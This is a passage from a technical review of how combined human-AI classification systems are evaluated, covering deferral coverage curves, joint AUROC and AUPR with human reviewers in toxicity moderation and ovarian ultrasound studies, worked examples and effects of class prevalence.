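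A later paper on the same data, *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues, 2025), reports that doctors read 2,660 of the 3,652 cases and made 51,179 assessments. That is about 19 for each case they read, or 14 per case across the whole dataset.

The 2024 study compared seven types of model, all built on the same image network. They included a network with standard training, an ensemble of networks, and methods that average over many versions of a network or an image. Each model decided the cases where its prediction was most certain, and a doctor decided the rest. Konuk and colleagues tested the systems on 278 patients from the same centres as the training data, on patients from two other hospitals, and on images from 15 ultrasound devices not used in training.

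All the joint systems did better at their best coverage than either the doctors or the models alone. On images from unfamiliar devices, joint F1 was about 4% higher than that of either alone, and the doctors spent 75% less time. If every exam takes equally long, that saving corresponds to a coverage of about 0.75. Sending doctors more patients than they received at the best coverage made the results worse. In unfamiliar settings, the best coverage sent more patients to doctors.

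The best coverage also differed greatly between methods. On patients from familiar centres, joint F1 for SVGD, which trains a varied group of networks together, peaked at a coverage of 0.6, with doctors deciding the other 40% of cases. For temperature scaling, which rescales a single network's probabilities to make them better calibrated, it peaked at 0.95, with doctors deciding 5%. One likely reason is that doctors had more to correct with SVGD, whose F1 on its own was 0.741, the lowest of the seven, compared with 0.787 for temperature scaling.

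The exact positions of these peaks are less certain than the general pattern because, with 278 patients, a handful of different decisions could move a peak. For each type of model, the researchers also reported whichever certainty measure gave the lowest joint risk at any cutoff. A hospital would have to choose its measure and cutoff beforehand. Konuk and colleagues warn that a cutoff chosen on validation data may not suit unfamiliar patients.

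The doctors' skill also affected the curves. The supplement, *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, plots joint F1 for each level of expertise. The differences between levels are largest at low coverage, where doctors make most of the decisions.

Since then, a better model has narrowed the advantage of combining model and expert. Christiansen and colleagues used a newer network design and always tested the model on centres whose data had not been used to train it. The model alone reached an F1 of 83.5%, against 79.5% for a single expert. They then simulated a system in which the model and an expert both assessed every case and a second expert settled disagreements. Its F1 was 83.56%, practically the same as the model's, and it needed 1.15 human examinations per case.

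The same arrangement with a non-expert as first reader reached 82.7%, slightly below the model alone but well above the 77.2% of current practice, in which non-experts refer uncertain or suspicious cases to experts. It also cut referrals to experts by 63%. These results are single points because the system refers cases on disagreement and has no confidence cutoff to adjust. They do not show whether passing only the model's few least certain cases to an expert would have outperformed the model alone.

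### Why one budget isn't enough

Researchers evaluating a system rarely know how many reviewers it will have. Staff numbers, case volume and the harm that errors cause all change. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, the share of cases worth sending to a human rose from 1.7% to 44% as the assumed cost of a missed detection increased. A result at a 10% budget would have been of limited use at either extreme.

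A curve also shows how much an additional reviewer would improve accuracy. With a perfect reviewer, the slope of joint accuracy against the review budget is the share of model errors among the next cases in the queue. In the toxicity ranking of the ten comments, the second and third reviews each raise accuracy by 0.1, while the fourth, fifth and sixth add nothing. A platform with time for six reviews could therefore drop to three without losing accuracy, but dropping to one would undo all of the improvement. The average review efficiency at six reviews, 2/6, does not show this difference.

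Comparing methods at different budgets can be misleading. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tests ways of deferring individual pixels when a model divides an image into regions. One policy removed 79.5% of the error by deferring 25% of the pixels. Another removed about 55% by deferring about 12%. The second removed more error per deferred pixel, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because a good ranking puts the most doubtful pixels first and each later pixel usually removes less error. Finding out which policy is better would require comparing them at the same budget.

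The best method may depend on the review budget. In the environmental study, a method that learns directly from the input data was best when people reviewed 5–10% of cases. A version of Chow's rule was best at 15–20%, and ordinary selective classification was best at 30–50%. Only one of the rankings compared, a composite with hand-picked weights, could be ruled out at every budget shown.

In 2026, Soen and colleagues found a similar crossing on a set of medical images. A method that trains the deferral rule separately, after the model, did well when the system deferred less than about 30% of cases and much worse above that. Their curves plot accuracy against the deferral rate from 0 to 100%. The "expert" that handled deferred cases was usually a larger neural network, so the curves compare the rankings of cases but provide little evidence about human reviewers.

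Such crossings wouldn't happen under ideal conditions. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that, with a perfect reviewer and a fixed budget, the best policy is to review the cases with scores closest to 0.5. Ranking by uncertainty would then have the highest accuracy curve at every budget, but this result requires the scores to be true probabilities. In the ten-comment example, the model gives the harmless comment B a score of 0.85, so ranking by uncertainty doesn't reach it until the seventh review.

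### How recent papers report accuracy and workload

Researchers plotted the whole system's performance against coverage before the joint-risk curve was introduced. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) did this with a simulated expert in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, and their plots run from the expert making every decision to the classifier making every decision. Papers from 2025 and 2026 use several versions of these plots, and some papers use no curve.

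Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, plot one curve for system accuracy and another for the experts' workload. Their method uses conformal prediction to give each case a set of plausible labels. If the set contains a single label, the model decides, and if it contains several, the case goes to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. The horizontal axis of both plots is the miscoverage rate, the allowed chance that the set omits the right label.

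That axis shows the miscoverage rate, not the review budget. With one of the scoring rules, raising the rate reduces the experts' workload only up to a point. Beyond that point, the rule produces more and more empty sets, which also go to an expert, and the workload grows again. To find the accuracy at a given budget, a reader has to look up the workload in one plot and the matching accuracy in the other.

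Bary and colleagues' system was more accurate than both the model and the best expert across a range of intermediate settings. On images of skin lesions, where the experts were simulated, one version reached 90.8% accuracy while deferring 32% of cases, compared with 83.9% for the model and 80.6% for the best expert.

Their table comparing methods is harder to interpret because each method defers a different share of cases. With a smaller image network, the new method was 89.6% accurate and deferred 39% of cases. An older method with a pre-trained classifier was 89.2% accurate and deferred 15%. A clinic that could review only 15% of its cases would probably prefer the older method, although it ranks second on accuracy.

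*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) also reports system error and coverage as pairs of numbers in tables. Its new method had lower error and higher coverage than the two standard ones in every setting tested, so a reader can rank its results against theirs without a curve. The tables still don't show what would happen if the operator had to halve the number of deferrals.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) plots system accuracy against coverage from 0 to 1. Its simulated reviewers improve briefly at the start of a session and then tire as they handle more cases. For images of colon tissue, their accuracy begins at 80–90%, peaks at 90–100% and eventually falls towards 60–70%. The usual way of building a curve would be inaccurate for such reviewers, because it reuses one recorded decision for each case whether the reviewer sees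 a tenth of the cases or all of them. If reviewers tire, a larger budget makes them less accurate on cases they would have got right under a smaller one.

Zhang and colleagues' method had the highest accuracy at every coverage level they tested, partly because it accounts for the reviewer's accumulated workload when deciding whether to defer. The older methods' curves crossed. One that trains its deferral rule separately was more accurate than the others at high coverage and less accurate at low coverage.

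Coverage curves can be produced by different procedures. Soen and colleagues draw each curve by moving the cutoff on one trained scoring function, so an operator could change the budget at any time. Zhang and colleagues instead set a target coverage during training. For a coverage of about 0.4, for example, they penalise the system whenever it sends fewer than 55% or more than 65% of cases to the human. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) uses a similar penalty to compare methods at the same coverage. Each point on a curve made this way is a separately trained system, so an operator whose staff shrinks may have to train a new one.

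## AUROC and AUPR of the combined system at one review budget

Joint accuracy depends on the decision threshold, which is 0.5 in the ten-comment example. Partly for this reason, Kivlichan and colleagues preferred the AUROC and AUPR of the combined system, which cover every threshold. They called these measures "Oracle-Model Collaborative AUC".

### One queue, every threshold

To compute the joint AUROC, an evaluator fixes the review budget and sends the highest-ranked comments to a perfect reviewer. The evaluator then moves the decision threshold from above the highest score to below the lowest, keeping the same set of reviewed comments throughout. At each threshold, the model labels the unreviewed comments, and the reviewed ones keep their correct labels. The whole system's recall and false positive rate at each threshold give one point on the ROC curve, and the area under that curve is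 the joint AUROC. The joint AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall for the same thresholds.

Suppose moderators review D and E, the two most uncertain of the ten comments. A, D and G are toxic, and the other seven are harmless. With the threshold above every score, the model flags nothing, but the moderators have already labelled D toxic, so recall starts at 1/3 with no false positives. As the threshold falls, the model flags A first, which raises recall to 2/3. It then flags the harmless comments B, C and F, which raises the false positive rate to 3/7. Flagging G raises recall to 1, and flagging H, I and J raises the false positive rate to 6/7. The rate can't go any higher because the moderators have labelled E harmless.

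The area under these steps is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1 × 3/7, or 5/7. The strip to the right of the last point is 1/7 wide and 1 high, which brings the joint AUROC to 6/7, or 0.857. The model alone has an AUROC of 0.714.

Neither the toxicity nor the uncertainty review score depends on the decision threshold, so the queue can stay fixed as the threshold changes. This keeps the calculation simple, but most points on the curve then describe a system whose queue doesn't suit its threshold. The uncertainty score is always highest at a predicted toxicity of 0.5, whatever the threshold, and the joint AUROC doesn't capture any benefit from changing the queue with the threshold.

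### A formula for the joint AUROC

The definition of the AUROC as the chance that a random toxic comment ranks above a random harmless one leads to a short formula. A perfect reviewer in effect moves every reviewed toxic comment to the top of the ranking and every reviewed harmless one to the bottom. A pair can then be in the wrong order only if moderators reviewed neither comment. Let p be the share of toxic comments that they review (not a model score, as in earlier sections) and n the share of harmless ones. A share (1 − p)(1 − n) of all pairs then contains no reviewed comment, and the model's own ranking settles those. Therefore

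joint AUROC = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − n)(1 − AUROC of the unreviewed comments).

Reviewing D and E covers one of the three toxic comments and one of the seven harmless ones, so (1 − p)(1 − n) = 2/3 × 6/7 = 4/7. The model ranks 9 of the 12 remaining pairs correctly, so its AUROC on the unreviewed comments is 0.75, and the formula gives 1 − 4/7 × 1/4 = 0.857, as before. Reviewing A and B, the comments with the highest scores, also covers one comment of each kind. The model's AUROC on the other eight is 8/12, so the joint AUROC is 1 − 4/7 × 1/3 = 0.810.

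In this second case, the unreviewed comments are harder to rank than the full set (AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.714). The joint AUROC still rises because three in seven pairs now contain a reviewed comment and are certain to be in the right order.

Random review removes a larger share of ranking errors than of wrong verdicts. In a large dataset, it makes both p and n about equal to α, so the share of pairs in the wrong order is multiplied by about (1 − α)². A random 20% review therefore removes about 36% of the ranking errors but only 20% of the wrong verdicts. With ten comments and two reviews, the exact chance that neither comment in a given pair is reviewed is 28/45. The model ranks 6 of the 21 pairs wrongly, so the average joint AUROC is 1 − 28/45 × 6/21, or about 0.822, which is higher than when the two highest-scoring comments are reviewed.

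*AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) reports the last term in the formula, the AUROC on the accepted cases alone, as a separate measure. On the Adult dataset, one method's value rose from 0.929 at a target coverage of 0.99 to 0.958 at 0.80. Converting 0.958 to a joint AUROC requires knowing how many positives and negatives the method deferred. If it deferred a fifth of each, the joint AUROC with a perfect reviewer would be 1 − 0.64 × 0.042, or 0.973.

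### Joint AUPR

Precision has no equally simple formula, because it depends on the numbers of true and false positives together, but we can still compute the AUPR from the reordered ranking. After moderators review D and E, the order is D, A, B, C, F, G, H, I, J, E. The toxic comments are in places 1, 2 and 6, where precision is 1, 1 and 3/6. Each adds a third to recall, so the AUPR, summed in steps, is (1 + 1 + 3/6)/3 = 0.833. Researchers call this sum the average precision.

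The model alone ranks the toxic comments 1st, 4th and 7th, where precision is 1, 2/4 and 3/7, so its average precision is 0.643. If moderators review A and B, the two comments with the highest scores, A stays first and B drops to last. D and G move up to 3rd and 6th, which raises average precision to 0.722. The mean over all 45 possible pairs of reviews is about 0.759, so random review again does better on average than reviewing the highest scores.

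### Why accuracy favours the other queue

Joint accuracy ranks the review strategies in the opposite order.

| Comments reviewed | Joint accuracy | Joint AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| Most uncertain (D, E) | 0.70 | 0.857 | 0.833 |
| Random, on average | 0.76 | 0.822 | 0.759 |
| Highest scores (A, B) | 0.80 | 0.810 | 0.722 |

Accuracy depends on how many verdicts are wrong at a threshold of 0.5, while the AUROC depends on how many pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment are in the wrong order. The model puts six pairs in the wrong order. The toxic comment D ranks below the harmless B and C, and the toxic comment G ranks below B, C, E and F. Reviewing D corrects two of these pairs, and reviewing E corrects a third. Reviewing B corrects only two, and reviewing A corrects none because A already ranked above every harmless comment.

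Reviewing D and E doesn't improve accuracy because the model classifies both correctly at a threshold of 0.5. But D scores 0.55, so the model would miss it at any threshold above that, and it would wrongly flag E at any threshold below 0.45. The joint AUROC is higher because the reviewers would prevent these errors, even though the platform currently makes neither.

That credit matters if the platform can change its threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the model alone flags only A and misses D and G, so its accuracy is 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.9 therefore improves accuracy as much as having moderators review A and B at the old threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, reviewing A and B leaves accuracy at 0.8, while reviewing D and E raises it to 0.9 because only G remains wrong.

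The reversal isn't limited to two reviews. Here are both measures as the queue grows, with ties broken as before.

| Reviews | Accuracy (toxicity ranking) | Accuracy (uncertainty ranking) | AUROC (toxicity ranking) | AUROC (uncertainty ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.714 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
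| 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.905 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.952 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At every budget, the toxicity ranking is at least as good on accuracy and the uncertainty ranking is at least as good on AUROC.

The best possible queue also differs between accuracy and the AUROC. For accuracy, it contains only wrong verdicts, here any two of B, C and G. *Cohort-Based Active Modality Acquisition* (2025) is about choosing which cases in a group should get an additional kind of data. Its upper reference point for the AUROC is a selection procedure that is given all the right answers and, at each step, picks the case that raises the group's AUROC most. If we replace the additional data with a correct label, this procedure picks G first, because G is in four of the six wrong pairs, and then D. These two reviews bring the joint AUROC to 1. Accuracy at a threshold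 of 0.5 is still only 0.8, because B and C score above it, but a threshold of 0.9 would make every decision right.

### Closing the curve

With a perfect reviewer, the joint ROC curve stops at a false positive rate of 1 − n, so software that adds up the area only as far as the last point leaves out a strip of width n. For the queue of D and E, this gives an AUROC of 0.714 instead of 0.857. The model alone also has an AUROC of 0.714, so the reviews would appear not to improve it.

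This mistake is easy to make with standard software. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.metrics.AUC* approximates the area with a sum over a set of thresholds, 200 by default. The lowest threshold flags every case for a model alone, so the model's curve reaches the corner (1, 1) automatically, but the programmer has to add that corner for a combined system.

The precision-recall curve has its gap on the left, at recalls below p, because the system flags every reviewed toxic comment at any threshold. Average precision treats precision as 1 across this gap. A sum that starts at the first plotted point would give 0.5 for the queue of D and E, less than the model's own 0.643.

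Kivlichan and colleagues refer to "the standard AUC algorithms" for the area and don't mention an added corner. Their code is public, and the queue of A and B is a convenient test for it or any other implementation. The correct result is 0.810. A result of 0.667 means the strip is missing, and 0.714 means the reviews weren't included in the calculation. Both faults give the same result on the queue of D and E.

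The published results suggest that the code closes the curve. At small budgets, the highest-scoring comments should be mostly toxic, so n is close to zero and a missing strip would barely lower the toxicity ranking's joint AUROC. It would lower the uncertainty ranking's joint AUROC more, because that ranking selects more harmless comments. The uncertainty ranking would then probably have had the lower joint AUROC at some budgets, but it had the higher one at all of them.

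Another warning sign is a joint AUROC that falls as the budget grows. The AUROC can't fall with a perfect reviewer and a fixed ranking, because an additional review never puts a pair in the wrong order. A missing strip can cause a large fall. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments in the study were toxic, so at a 20% budget, moderators would have to see at least 11.5% of the harmless comments even if they saw every toxic one. The unclosed area could then be at most about 0.885, well below the 0.97 that the models achieved alone.

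The problem is harder when reviewers make mistakes. If they label harmless comments toxic, the system has false positives even with the threshold above every score. If they clear toxic comments, recall stays below 1 even with the threshold below every score. The curve then starts to the right of the left edge and ends below the top edge, and the data don't determine how to connect it to the corners.

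If the moderator who misjudges only D reviews D and E, both end up labelled harmless, and the curve ends at a false positive rate of 6/7 and a recall of 2/3. Drawing a straight line from there to (1, 1) gives an area of 0.548. Extending the curve horizontally and then vertically to (1, 1) gives 0.524. The two conventions differ only in how they treat the pair D and E, which have the same label, so neither ranks above the other. The pair counts as half right with the straight line and as wrong with the horizontal one.

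The choice of convention matters more as the budget grows, because more pairs consist of two reviewed comments that the moderator gave the same label. If the same moderator reviews all ten comments, the ROC curve has only one point between its corners, with a recall of 2/3 and no false positives. Straight lines from that point to both corners give an area of 0.833, and the horizontal extension gives 0.667. A joint AUROC for real reviewers is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the convention.

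### The 2021 moderation benchmark

Kivlichan and colleagues introduced these measures and a benchmark called CoToMoD. They trained and tested their models on about 200,000 comments written on Wikipedia discussion pages between 2004 and 2015. To see whether the results held on unfamiliar text, they also tested the models on a million comments from news sites. They simulated reviewers with review budgets of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of comments.

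The simplest of the five methods used the score of a single BERT network. The other four were MC Dropout; a deep ensemble, which averaged ten separately trained networks; SNGP, which changes the network so that its uncertainty grows for inputs unlike the training data; and an ensemble of SNGP networks. The researchers trained one version of each method with the usual cross-entropy loss and another with focal loss, which emphasises difficult examples. They tested every version with both review rankings.

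Before any review, the models performed almost equally on the Wikipedia comments, with AUROC between 0.9729 and 0.9742 and AUPR between 0.801 and 0.812 across all ten combinations of method and loss. By comparison, Kivlichan and colleagues report that ranking by uncertainty instead of toxicity raised joint AUROC by about 0.01 and joint AUPR by about 0.05. An increase of 0.01 in AUROC removes more than a third of the remaining ranking errors, because the models were less than 0.03 from a perfect AUROC before review.

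Checking a random 20% of comments would raise the plain BERT model's AUROC from 0.973 to about 0.983, according to the formula for random review. A joint AUROC of 0.98 at that budget would therefore be a poor result, even though it is higher than the model's AUROC alone.

The SNGP ensemble trained with focal loss, with comments ranked by uncertainty, had the highest joint AUROC on Wikipedia. It also had the highest joint AUPR at every budget. Among the models with the usual training, the deep ensemble with uncertainty ranking had the highest joint AUPR up to a budget of about 10%. Above that, some systems that ranked comments by toxicity had a higher joint AUPR.

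The effect of focal loss helps explain why joint accuracy favoured toxicity at the larger budgets. Focal loss raised the plain model's accuracy by 2.5 points but barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.9734 to 0.9730. The model therefore ranked comments about as well without focal loss, and most of its additional errors must have come from a threshold of 0.5 that didn't suit its scores.

If those errors were mainly harmless comments with scores above 0.5, as Kivlichan and colleagues' account of the false positives suggests, reviewers working through a long queue ranked by toxicity correct them one at a time. Raising the threshold would correct many of them without any review. Every correction the reviewers make raises joint accuracy, but the effect on joint AUROC is much smaller because many of these comments already ranked below most of the toxic ones.

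The crossover point is less certain. Toxicity is briefly ahead at a budget of 2% in the review efficiency figure and ahead above 10% in the joint accuracy figure, but in the review effectiveness figure uncertainty finds more errors up to about 15%. For one model at one budget, all three measures depend only on how many errors reach the reviewers, so the same ranking must do best on all three. The differences must come from approximations in the calculation or from comparing curves for different models.

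Kivlichan and colleagues also report that uncertainty ranking raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. That gain can't hold at every budget, given the crossover at 2%.

The benchmark assumes that the model can remove comments without approval. Kivlichan and colleagues point out that some platforms might require a moderator to approve every removal, and for these they suggest a queue that mixes very toxic and very uncertain comments. On such a platform, a toxic comment outside the queue stays up whatever its score, so joint AUROC would credit the system with removals it isn't allowed to make.

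### Failure AUROC is a different measure

The failure AUROC is the chance that a correct model prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. It measures how well a review score separates the model's wrong predictions from its correct ones, and it doesn't depend on a review budget. Kivlichan and colleagues report it separately as "Calibration AUROC".

The ten comments give 21 pairs of one wrong and one correct verdict. The wrong verdict is more uncertain in 11 pairs, and C and F tie, so the failure AUROC is 11.5/21, or 0.548. Using the toxicity score as the review score instead ranks the wrong verdict higher in 15 pairs, for a failure AUROC of 0.714, which matches the model's ordinary AUROC only by coincidence. Here, failure AUROC and joint accuracy are both higher with the toxicity ranking, while joint AUROC is higher with the uncertainty ranking.

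Later work has confused the two measures. Traub and colleagues describe the Oracle-Model Collaborative AUC as a failure AUROC. In their account, one applies a fixed cutoff to the confidence scores, sets the errors beyond it to zero, then calculates the failure AUROC or its average-precision counterpart. They conclude that the collaborative AUC has the same weaknesses as the failure AUROC, which ignores the model's accuracy.

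That account doesn't match the original definition, in which the threshold on the toxicity score varies and the model's ranking of toxic and harmless comments directly affects the result. The two calculations give very different results for the ten comments. Reviewing D and E corrects no errors, so Traub and colleagues' version stays at 0.548, while the joint AUROC rises from 0.714 to 0.857. A third review corrects C and raises the joint AUROC to 0.905, but Traub and colleagues' version falls to 7/16, or 0.44, because C, the most uncertain of the three errors, now counts as a correct verdict with low confidence.

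*PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tests large pretrained models on many tasks and reports an "Oracle Collaborative AUROC" at a budget of 0.5% for three image datasets. The largest model scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10, 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on ImageNet. These tasks have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, so no single threshold divides positive from negative cases, and the original definition doesn't apply directly. *PLEX* also notes that AUROC is "not well-defined for multi-class classification" and uses joint accuracy for a text task with many classes.

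The image results can't be values of the measure that Traub and colleagues describe either. Tran and colleagues separately report a failure AUROC of 0.877 for their largest model on ImageNet. Correcting the least confident errors without changing their confidence can only lower that number, as the review of C did, so it can't produce 0.98. Tran and colleagues may have turned each image into yes-or-no questions, one per class, but their discussion of the results doesn't give a rule for doing so.

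They also found that the image results were the same at budgets of 1%, 2% and 5%, and took this to be the models' limit with a perfect reviewer. But with such a reviewer, the limit of a joint AUROC is 1, which it reaches at the latest when every example is reviewed. Raising the budget from 0.5% to 5% would lift a joint AUROC of 0.940, the smallest model's result on ImageNet, to about 0.945 even if the examples for review were chosen at random. So these image scores shouldn't be compared with joint AUROCs from content moderation.

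The text results in the same paper are easier to interpret. Tran and colleagues ranked eight methods by joint AUROC on two binary classification tasks, detecting toxic comments and judging whether one sentence follows from another. MC Dropout did best on toxic comments, and larger models almost always ranked higher than smaller ones.

A good score on a failure-prediction measure doesn't guarantee a good combined system. In the moderation benchmark, the models trained with cross-entropy ranked the same by area under the curve of review efficiency against review effectiveness as they did by review efficiency at small budgets. The two rankings agreed less closely for the models trained with focal loss. The SNGP ensemble had the highest review efficiency, but MC Dropout and the single SNGP network had slightly larger areas.

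The two failure measures can also move in opposite directions. On Wikipedia comments, focal loss raised the plain model's failure AUROC from 0.923 to 0.941 but lowered the area under the efficiency–effectiveness curve from 0.405 to 0.380. For the ovarian ultrasound models, *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* reports that the failure AUROC and other standard measures varied between methods, while a summary of joint F1 stayed about the same.

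### Use since 2022

Besides *PLEX*, Traub and colleagues name a 2023 paper by Dehghani and colleagues that reported the measure at a budget of 0.5%. The 2025 and 2026 deferral studies in the previous section mostly report the accuracy, error or F1 of the whole system instead. Several of them classify images into more than two classes, for which joint AUROC has no agreed definition. Human mistakes are also easier to include in accuracy because it needs no convention for the ends of a curve.

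The most similar recent measure is in *Cohort-Based Active Modality Acquisition*, which calculates AUROC and AUPR over a whole group after some of its cases have received additional data. No human reviewer is involved. Cases with additional data get new scores, which may still be wrong, and the other cases keep their old scores. A perfect reviewer is the special case in which the new score always ranks a positive case above every negative one and a negative case below every positive one.

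## What rare positives do to each measure

Three of the ten comments in the running example are toxic. The share is usually much smaller in real moderation data, which affects accuracy, AUROC and AUPR in different ways.

### One model at two prevalences

Suppose a model gives every comment a high, medium or low score. It scores 60% of toxic comments high, 30% medium and 10% low, and it scores 2% of harmless comments high, 18% medium and 80% low. These percentages fix the ROC curve, whose area is 0.901 if ties count as half. The prevalence, or share of comments that are toxic, can still vary. The table shows 10,000 comments at two prevalences, with the model flagging only those that score high.

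| | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged | 600 of 1,000 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 180 of 9,000 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy | 0.942 | 0.976 |
| Accuracy of flagging nothing | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| AUROC | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| AUPR | 0.57 | 0.15 |

Accuracy is the average of the model's success rates on toxic comments (60%) and harmless ones (98%), weighted by how common each kind is, so it rises towards 98% as toxic comments become rarer. When 1% of comments are toxic, the model is more accurate than when 10% are, but less accurate than a rule that flags nothing.

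Precision falls because the harmless comments now supply more false alarms than the toxic ones supply hits. If π is the prevalence,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

The AUPR averages precision over recall, so it falls too. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, found the same pattern with continuous scores. They lowered prevalence from 50% to 1% by repeating each negative case 99 times. The AUROC stayed at 0.866, but the average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

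### Why AUPR values don't transfer between datasets

A random ranking has an AUPR about equal to the prevalence, here 0.10 or 0.01, because its precision is on average the same at every recall. In small datasets the expected value is higher, because average precision is calculated only at the ranks where a toxic comment appears. For ten comments with three toxic, it is 0.45 rather than the prevalence of 0.30, so the model's 0.643 is a smaller improvement over chance than the prevalence would suggest.

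An AUPR of 0.30 could therefore come from a useless model on one dataset and a strong one on another. Some researchers divide by the prevalence to correct for this. *CODE-II* (2025), a dataset of heart recordings, treats an AUPR of 0.60 at 5% prevalence as 12 times better than random. But dividing gives the three-score model 5.7 at 10% toxicity and 15 at 1%, although the model hasn't changed. Subtracting the prevalence gives 0.47 and 0.14, so the same model looks worse when toxicity is rarer. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried subtraction, division and rescaling in simulations, and none removed the effect of prevalence. The size of the correction depends on the shape of the model's curve.

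The AUROC is stable only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Suppose ten more harmless comments join the running example, all scoring below 0.05. The model still puts six pairs in the wrong order, but there are now 51 pairs instead of 21, so its AUROC rises from 0.714 to 0.882. Average precision stays at 0.643 because every toxic comment keeps its rank. Richardson and colleagues saw the same effect when they added low-scoring negatives to real data on antibodies. A platform can therefore raise its AUROC by adding obviously harmless traffic to its test set, without improving any decision on the original comments.

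### How review changes the mix

In the 1% stream, the model gives high scores to 258 comments. A perfect reviewer who checks them all sees 60% of the toxic comments and 2% of the harmless ones. Toxic comments then make up 0.41% of those left to the model, down from 1% of the whole stream. In the 10% stream, checking the same percentages of toxic and harmless comments takes 780 reviews.

| | 10% toxic, 780 reviews | 1% toxic, 258 reviews |
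|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.942 → 0.960 | 0.976 → 0.996 |
| AUROC | 0.901 → 0.915 | 0.901 → 0.915 |
| AUPR | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.15 → 0.62 |

The joint AUROC is the same in both streams because it depends only on the share of each class that people review and on how well the model ranks the rest. The AUPR rises far more in the 1% stream, where reviewers clear 198 false alarms that had outnumbered the 60 hits. The reviews therefore appear to help a great deal when judged by AUPR alone and very little when judged by AUROC alone.

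At a fixed budget, even the joint AUROC depends on prevalence. With only 258 reviews, the 10% stream would have a joint AUROC of about 0.907, because the queue would include a fifth of its toxic comments instead of three fifths. It helps to compare the budget with the prevalence, because reviewing every toxic comment requires a budget of at least 1% of the comments in one stream and 10% in the other.

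Measuring the model only on the comments it decides alone can also mislead. In the 1% stream, its AUPR is 0.013 on the unreviewed comments, compared with 0.15 on the whole stream. A team that monitors only automated decisions would see AUPR drop on the day review began, even though the model's scores had not changed.

### From Wikipedia to news comments

When Kivlichan and colleagues moved their models from Wikipedia to news comments, the results reflected both these effects and a real loss of skill. The table gives the results for the plain BERT model without review. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's score and the true label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless), so lower is better.

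| | Wikipedia | News sites |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic share of the full dataset | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy | 0.923 | 0.963 |
| Accuracy of flagging nothing | 0.904 | 0.975 |
| Brier score | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| Brier score of a constant guess | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.780 |
| AUPR | 0.802 | 0.669 |

I calculated both reference rows, flagging nothing and the constant guess, from the toxic shares. The constant guess gives every comment a score equal to the toxic share. On news comments, the model was less accurate than flagging nothing, and its Brier score was no better than that of the constant guess. Accuracy nevertheless rose by four points. All five methods with the usual training did worse than flagging nothing, and all five with focal loss did slightly better.

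Rarer toxicity alone would have left the AUROC near 0.973. Its fall to 0.780 means the model ranks news comments much worse, which is plausible given their different topics and vocabulary. The fall in AUPR reflects both the worse ranking and the lower prevalence. Dividing AUPR by prevalence would even show an improvement, from about 8 times random to about 27 times.

The paper is inconsistent about how rare toxic examples are and how far AUROC drops. It gives toxic shares of 9.6% and 2.5% and later calls toxicity "much lower" in the news data, but its explanation of the rise in accuracy describes toxic examples there as "slightly less rare". The second phrase is probably a slip, since more toxicity would tend to lower accuracy. The text also puts the drop in AUROC at about 0.28, while the paper's table shows drops of 0.17 to 0.20.

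The AUROC and AUPR on news comments are also hard to reconcile. If 56% of the toxic comments ranked above every harmless one and the rest were scattered at random, the AUROC would be 0.78, but the AUPR at 2.5% toxicity would be about 0.59. For the AUPR to reach 0.669 at the same AUROC, some of the remaining toxic comments would have to rank below typical harmless ones. That can happen on unfamiliar text, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

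Prevalence may also have affected which comments were worth reviewing. On Wikipedia comments, ranking by uncertainty found more of the model's errors than ranking by toxicity for review budgets up to about 15%. On news comments, it did so only up to about 2%. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this difference to the lower share of toxic comments in the news data. A queue ranked by toxicity starts with the comments that have the highest toxicity scores, and when there are fewer of these, moderators reach the uncertain ones sooner.

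### Is AUPR better when positives are rare?

Many researchers think precision-recall plots are more informative than ROC plots when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that readers of ROC plots misjudge how reliable a classifier is on imbalanced data because they misinterpret specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. In the stream with 1% positives, a false positive rate of 2% looks excellent, but it means more than three false alarms for every hit. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* uses AUPR as one of its two main measures, partly because it penalises false positives more heavily than AUROC does when data are imbalanced.

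McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that imbalance is a reason to prefer AUPR. Their first theorem writes both areas in terms of the false positive rate at the score of each toxic comment:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR
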